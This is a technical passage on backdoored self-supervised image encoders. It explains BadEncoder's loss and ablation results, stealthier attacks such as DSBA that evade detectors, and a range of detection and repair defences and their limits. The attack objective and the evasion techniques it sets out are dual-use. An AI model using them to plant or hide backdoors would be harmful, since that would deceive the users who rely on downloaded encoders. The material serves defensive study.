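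*BridgePure* (2024) shows that a model trained on a small number of pictures, each in its original and protected versions, can also strip the protective noise from other pictures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* and found that most protections had been tested only against opponents who made little or no effort to adapt, and that there was little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

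## Changing a trained encoder's weights, and how backdoors are detected and removed

BadEncoder, a 2021 attack by Jia and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained encoder with a loss that is lowest when the encoder has a backdoor.

### The loss behind BadEncoder

Let f be the clean encoder, which stays fixed, and g a copy of it that the attacker trains further. The attacker also has a reference image r, an ordinary picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a Rottweiler from the web. Write x ⊕ e for a picture x with the trigger added, s for cosine similarity and E for the average over the attacker's unlabelled pictures. The loss is

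L = −E[ s(g(x ⊕ e), g(r)) ] − λ₁ s(g(r), f(r)) − λ₂ E[ s(g(x), f(x)) ]

The first term moves the vector of every triggered picture towards the Rottweiler's, whatever the picture shows. The second keeps the Rottweiler's vector where the clean encoder put it, so the shelter's classifier still recognises the breed. The third does the same for all other clean pictures, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

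The first term alone would allow collapse. If both weights are 1 and two unrelated pictures have an average similarity of 0.2, the untouched encoder has a loss of −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. An encoder that returns the Rottweiler's vector for every picture has the same loss, −1 − 1 − 0.2 = −2.2, while a perfect backdoor has a loss of −3. The third term therefore prevents collapse, as the negatives do in SimCLR.

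Jia and colleagues left out each term in turn, using a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier for STL-10. The classifier reached 76.1% accuracy with the clean encoder.

| Term left out | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| first (trigger to reference) | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| second (reference stays put) | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| third (clean pictures stay put) | 50.1% | 9.1% |

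Leaving out the third term ruined both the accuracy and the attack, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture. The encoder presumably still gave the triggered pictures features similar to those of the reference picture, but the classifier assigned them a label the attacker didn't want.

The same thing can happen with all three terms in place. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks as the reference, and the attack success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The classifier had mistaken the second and third trucks for something else. Using all three pictures together gave a success rate of 99.2%. A low attack success rate here doesn't mean that the encoder is safe, because most triggered pictures may still be classified as one wrong class that the attacker didn't choose.

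Across six combinations of training data and downstream task, the attack succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time. On two published encoders, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time for Google's SimCLR encoder for ImageNet and at least 99.3% for CLIP. Accuracy on clean pictures mostly changed by less than one percentage point. On photographs of house numbers it rose by 8 to 11 points, so a user who compared the clean and tampered encoders on that task would have picked the tampered one.

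### How much the original objective matters

Because the attacker supplies the loss, the choice between SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL can affect the attack only through the weights each method produces. Jia and colleagues' experiments can't show how much this matters, because they used SimCLR and CLIP, which are both contrastive. A newer attack, *DSBA*, was tested against SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SwAV, a method that groups images into clusters. Its reported success is consistently high, but the results are shown in a chart without exact figures. Chen and colleagues, who developed the defence DEFUSE, ran BadEncoder on SimSiam, which like BYOL has no negatives, and reached 84.1% success. A related attack called DRUPE reached 99.8% on the same kind of encoder. These results agree with the earlier test in which an attacker supplied poisoned pairs directly and four objectives were within 2.4 points of one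 another on ImageNet-100.

Since 2021, the attack has mainly become harder to detect. BadEncoder adds the same visible patch to every triggered picture, and these pictures form their own cluster in feature space. DSBA trains a second network to produce a different faint trigger for each picture, and adds loss terms that keep the feature vectors of triggered pictures statistically similar to those of clean ones. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual feature vectors, was about 97% accurate against BadEncoder but only 48% accurate against DSBA, no better than guessing. *FIDA*, also from 2026, is another variant.

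### Removing poisoned pictures and training again

An honest provider who has collected poisoned pictures can try to find them and retrain the encoder without them. Tejankar and colleagues, who had run the square attack on MoCo v2, MoCo v3 and BYOL, developed PatchSearch to find such pictures. It groups the training pictures by their feature vectors, uses the groups in place of classes, and looks for patches that move other pictures into a different group when pasted onto them. PatchSearch needs all the training pictures but no labels.

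Chen and colleagues later tested PatchSearch and DEFUSE on SimSiam in a harder setting, with 1% of the pictures poisoned and each defence allowed to discard at most 10% of the data. They also tried adding a classifier that uses 10,000 clean pictures to learn to recognise poisoned ones. The table shows their results for the coloured square.

| Filter | Poison removed | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
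|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 65.1% | 51.2% |
| PatchSearch | 23.1% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
| PatchSearch with classifier | 98.3% | 66.5% | 0.9% |
| DEFUSE | 43.8% | 65.9% | 49.1% |
| DEFUSE with classifier | 99.8% | 65.8% | 0.1% |

Removing almost half of the poison hardly helped, but removing nearly all of it stopped the attack without reducing accuracy. The rise to 58.1% after PatchSearch removed some of the poison suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

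PatchSearch did much worse on CLIP. Even with the added classifier, it found only 26.9% of the poisoned pairs, and the attack success rate stayed at 93.0%. This failure must have a cause other than PatchSearch's assumption that triggers are visible coloured patches, which Chen and colleagues criticise, because the trigger in this attack was a visible patch.

Filtering doesn't help the shelter against BadEncoder, because only the attacker has the pictures used for the tampering. The same comparison reports 0.1% for BadEncoder after DEFUSE with the classifier, but a defender would need those pictures to filter them.

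### Searching an encoder for its trigger

Someone who has only the finished encoder can look for a backdoor by checking whether adding a trigger makes its embeddings of different pictures much more similar. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding a trigger raised it from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

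Their method, DECREE, searches for a pattern with this effect. It pastes a candidate pattern t onto each picture x using a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

DECREE then adjusts t and m to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the altered pictures' vectors nearly identical. The formula in the paper, taken literally, would minimise the part of the picture that stays visible, which must be a mistake. Any encoder will give pictures the same vector if the pattern covers them completely, but a backdoored encoder does so even when the pattern covers only a small patch. DECREE therefore flags an encoder as backdoored if the normalised size of the mask is below 0.1.

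The search needs the encoder's weights and some clean pictures, but no labels, no downstream task and no knowledge of the target class. Feng and colleagues tested it on 444 encoders, including CLIP encoders and encoders trained on ImageNet, and report consistently high accuracy even without pictures from the original training set.

DECREE assumes that one fixed trigger works on every picture. DSBA's triggers differ from picture to picture, and the smallest masks DECREE found for its encoders had sizes between 0.15 and 0.36, all above the alarm threshold, so it flagged none of them. In the DEFUSE comparison, DECREE identified 0.1% of the pictures carrying BadEncoder's trigger. Chen and colleagues used it there to pick out individual pictures, so the result is little evidence of how well it does its usual job of judging whole encoders.

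SSL-Cleanse runs such a search and, like PatchSearch, treats clusters of feature vectors as classes. It then trains the encoder to stop responding to the trigger it finds. Relying on clusters is a weakness because a general-purpose encoder has no fixed list of classes, and the attacker's target may not match any cluster.

Another approach is to train a detector on many clean and tampered encoders. Jia and colleagues trained one on 200 of each, and it was right 52% of the time on six new encoders. They acknowledge that more examples might help. Feng and colleagues point out that the original version of this detector uses 2,048 tampered models and that making one tampered encoder by contrastive training can take 48 hours. At that rate, making 2,048 of them on a single machine would take more than 11 years.

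### Copying the encoder without its backdoor

A backdoored encoder can be repaired without identifying the trigger. Saha and colleagues used distillation, in which a new encoder learns to imitate the backdoored one on clean, unlabelled pictures. The trigger square never appears in these pictures, so the new encoder isn't trained to copy the response to it.

In a test on MoCo v2 with 1% of the training data poisoned, this method reduced false positives from 1,683 to 38, slightly below the number expected from random guessing. It also reduced accuracy on clean images from 50.1% to 44.6%.

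This result is good for safety, but 5.5 points is a large loss for a user who chose the encoder for its accuracy. Distillation also works only if the pictures are clean. If they came from the same web collection as the original data, some could contain the square, and the new encoder would learn to copy the old one's response to it.

### Moving the weights away from the backdoor

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents TSC, a method that repairs the encoder's weights directly. TSC uses the fact that swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's outputs.

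TSC makes a copy of the backdoored encoder and reorders its neurons so that they match the original as badly as possible. It then connects the two sets of weights with a curve:

w(t) = (1 − t)² a + 2t(1 − t) c + t² b

Here *a* is the original, *b* is the reordered copy, and *c* is a set of weights that TSC trains on clean pictures so that encoders along the curve work well. At *t* = 0.25, the value Peng and colleagues use for self-supervised encoders, the result is 56% *a*, 38% *c* and 6% *b*.

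Suppose one neuron responds to the square and another to a dog's muzzle, and these neurons are swapped in the copy. Mixing the two versions blurs both responses. Training c on clean pictures, which contain muzzles but not the square, restores only the response to the muzzle.

The first curve also lowers accuracy. TSC therefore reorders the new encoder's neurons to match the original's, connects the two encoders with a second curve and again picks a point on it. It runs the whole procedure twice.

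Peng and colleagues tested TSC on SimCLR encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, using 5% of the clean training pictures. They compared it with an older repair called MCR, which connects the backdoored encoder to a slightly fine-tuned version of itself. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean pictures, then the attack success rate.

| Downstream task | No repair | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 76.7% / 99.7% | 74.9% / 7.9% | 71.1% / 4.4% |
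| Traffic signs | 81.1% / 98.8% | 75.5% / 0.5% | 77.6% / 1.7% |
| House numbers | 63.1% / 98.7% | 57.4% / 65.6% | 64.1% / 10.3% |

Of the two methods, only TSC worked on all three tasks. On STL-10, though, the older method kept almost four points more accuracy, and its attack success rate was not much worse (7.9%, compared with 4.4% for TSC).

Peng and colleagues also prove that reordering the neurons raises an upper bound on the loss on poisoned pictures. They present this as proof that TSC raises the loss itself, but a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss, so the evidence for TSC comes from the experiments.

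The defender has to train c with the same objective as the encoder. For SimCLR, this requires a new projection head, since providers usually discard the old one. BYOL would also need a new predictor and a slow target, and the predictor would have to learn from a small set of pictures quickly enough to keep the encoder from collapsing. Peng and colleagues worked with SimCLR and CLIP, so it is an open question how well the repair would work for BYOL.

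### Why entanglement makes removal costly

The shelter's classifier learns only from clean photographs and doesn't use directions of feature space in which they don't vary, so a backdoor has to change the vector along directions in which clean photographs also vary. Suppose an encoder has three features and gives a clean Rottweiler the vector (1, 0, 0) and a clean poodle (0, 1, 0). If adding the square changed the poodle's vector to (0, 1, 1), the defender could delete the third feature without affecting clean pictures, but the classifier wouldn't use that feature anyway, so the backdoor wouldn't work. In a successful attack, the square changes the poodle's vector to something like (0.9, 0.4, 0). Deleting the first feature fixes this picture but also turns every clean Rottweiler's vector into (0, 0, 0).

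A defender therefore has to break the link earlier in the network, where the encoder still represents the square and the dog differently. Pruning failed to do this for the frequency pattern. Distillation and TSC don't need to locate the link, but they have to relearn much of the encoder from a limited set of pictures.

The pruning result is clearer evidence of entanglement than the accuracy lost in these repairs, because a repair can itself lower accuracy. TSC does so even in models that have no backdoor, and Saha and colleagues' 5.5-point loss may include some loss that copying an untampered encoder would also have caused.

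### Redrawing the picture from its features

Two defences from 2026 check each image instead of changing the encoder. Both come from the research group that developed the Noisy Alignment attack.

In DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues fine-tune a public image generator to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's feature vector. For an ordinary poodle, the generator draws something like a poodle. For a poodle with the square, the feature vector resembles a Rottweiler's, so the generator draws a Rottweiler. DEFUSE then uses a second, trusted encoder to compare the drawing with the original, and flags the original if the two are too different. Comparing pixels works much worse, because a feature vector doesn't record exactly where things are in the picture.

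DEFUSE needs a trusted encoder and clean pictures for the fine-tuning. It doesn't need labels or the suspect encoder's weights. Chen and colleagues used DINOv2 as the trusted encoder and tested DEFUSE on SimSiam and CLIP.

| Attack | Triggered pictures found | Flagged pictures that had the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Frequency pattern | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| Optimised trigger | 86.8% | 81.4% |
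| False captions | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 84.7% |

The values in the last column depend on how common triggers are. Detectors that were no better than chance scored about 50% in the same test, so about half of the pictures must have carried a trigger. For BadEncoder, the figures imply that DEFUSE flags about 17% of clean pictures. If only one in 100 pictures sent to the shelter had a trigger, about 95% of DEFUSE's alarms would be false at the same threshold.

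An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add faint noise that makes the drawing match the original better. This reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a triggered picture looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding random noise before the check raised the AUROC back to 0.90.

DEFUSE can also replace a suspicious picture with its redrawn version. On two CLIP backdoors, this lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.0% and from 88.9% to 0%. Accuracy on the triggered pictures rose from zero to only 22.0% and 28.4%, so the classifier still mislabeled most of them.

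### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

The Platonic Defense is named after the hypothesis that large encoders come to represent the world in compatible ways, even when trained separately. If so, a suspect encoder's representation of an image should usually be compatible with those of trusted encoders. Chen and colleagues train a small network to check this compatibility, using SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 as the trusted encoders.

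The training uses a contrastive loss, in which vectors that different encoders give for the same picture form a positive pair and vectors from different pictures serve as negatives. A second version of the network corrects a suspicious vector by moving it towards the value that the trusted encoders' outputs indicate. Both versions need clean pictures but no labels, triggers or access to the suspect encoder's weights.

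On encoders trained with DINO, the defence lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 99.2% to 3.4%. The attacks included the square, the frequency pattern, Noisy Alignment and BadEncoder. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, compared with 77.5% on clean pictures. The success rate of two attacks on CLIP fell to zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal judge, the average gap between matching and mismatched vectors is at least as large as the information the suspect encoder shares with the trusted ones. The proof assumes that a mismatched vector comes from a random other picture, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses a similar picture instead. Passing off one breed of dog as a very similar breed, for example, should cause much less disagreement than passing off a teapot as a dog.

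The defence also depends on the trusted encoders being clean. In a test with four of them, the attack success rate was zero when all were clean and 100% when all were corrupted. When only one was corrupted, the rate was 25.7% if that encoder was SigLIP 2 and zero in the other three cases.

If the shelter has DINOv2 and trusts it, it could just use DINOv2 instead of applying either defence to another encoder. Checking another encoder makes sense if that encoder is better at the task, for instance because its provider trained it on medical scans. But the trusted encoders may then be worst at judging the features that make the specialised one useful. DEFUSE reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on four sets of medical and aerial pictures, which is some reassurance.

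### What someone who downloads an encoder can check

None of these defences needs labels, but they differ in what else the user must have.

| Defence | Access to the encoder | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | ability to train it again | all the training pictures |
| DECREE | weights | some clean pictures |
| SSL-Cleanse | weights | unlabelled pictures to cluster |
| Distillation | outputs | clean pictures and the means to train a new encoder |
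| TSC | weights | clean pictures and the original training procedure |
| DEFUSE | outputs | clean pictures, an image generator and a trusted encoder |
| Platonic Defense | outputs | clean pictures and trusted encoders |

The easiest check is to compare the downloaded file's checksum with one the original provider has published. This shows whether a third party has altered the encoder and republished it. It doesn't help if the provider is dishonest or has unknowingly trained on poisoned images.

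A user with the weights can also run DECREE. If it flags the encoder, that is a good reason to reject it, but a negative result rules out only a small, fixed trigger. A customer who sends pictures to a company and gets back vectors can't run DECREE. They can use only the defences that work from outputs, and only if the company's terms and prices allow enough queries.

Scanning a finished classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor aimed at the digit one in pictures of house numbers, then scanned three classifiers built on the same encoder with NeuralCleanse, which flags scores above 2. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, but the classifiers for STL-10 and traffic signs scored 1.23 and 1.49, because neither task includes the digit. Jia and colleagues got only 1.34 for house numbers with a similar attack, so a classifier can pass the scan even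 when its task includes the target class. A shelter that gets a clean result for its dog classifier has learned little about the encoder and would have to check again before using it for another task.
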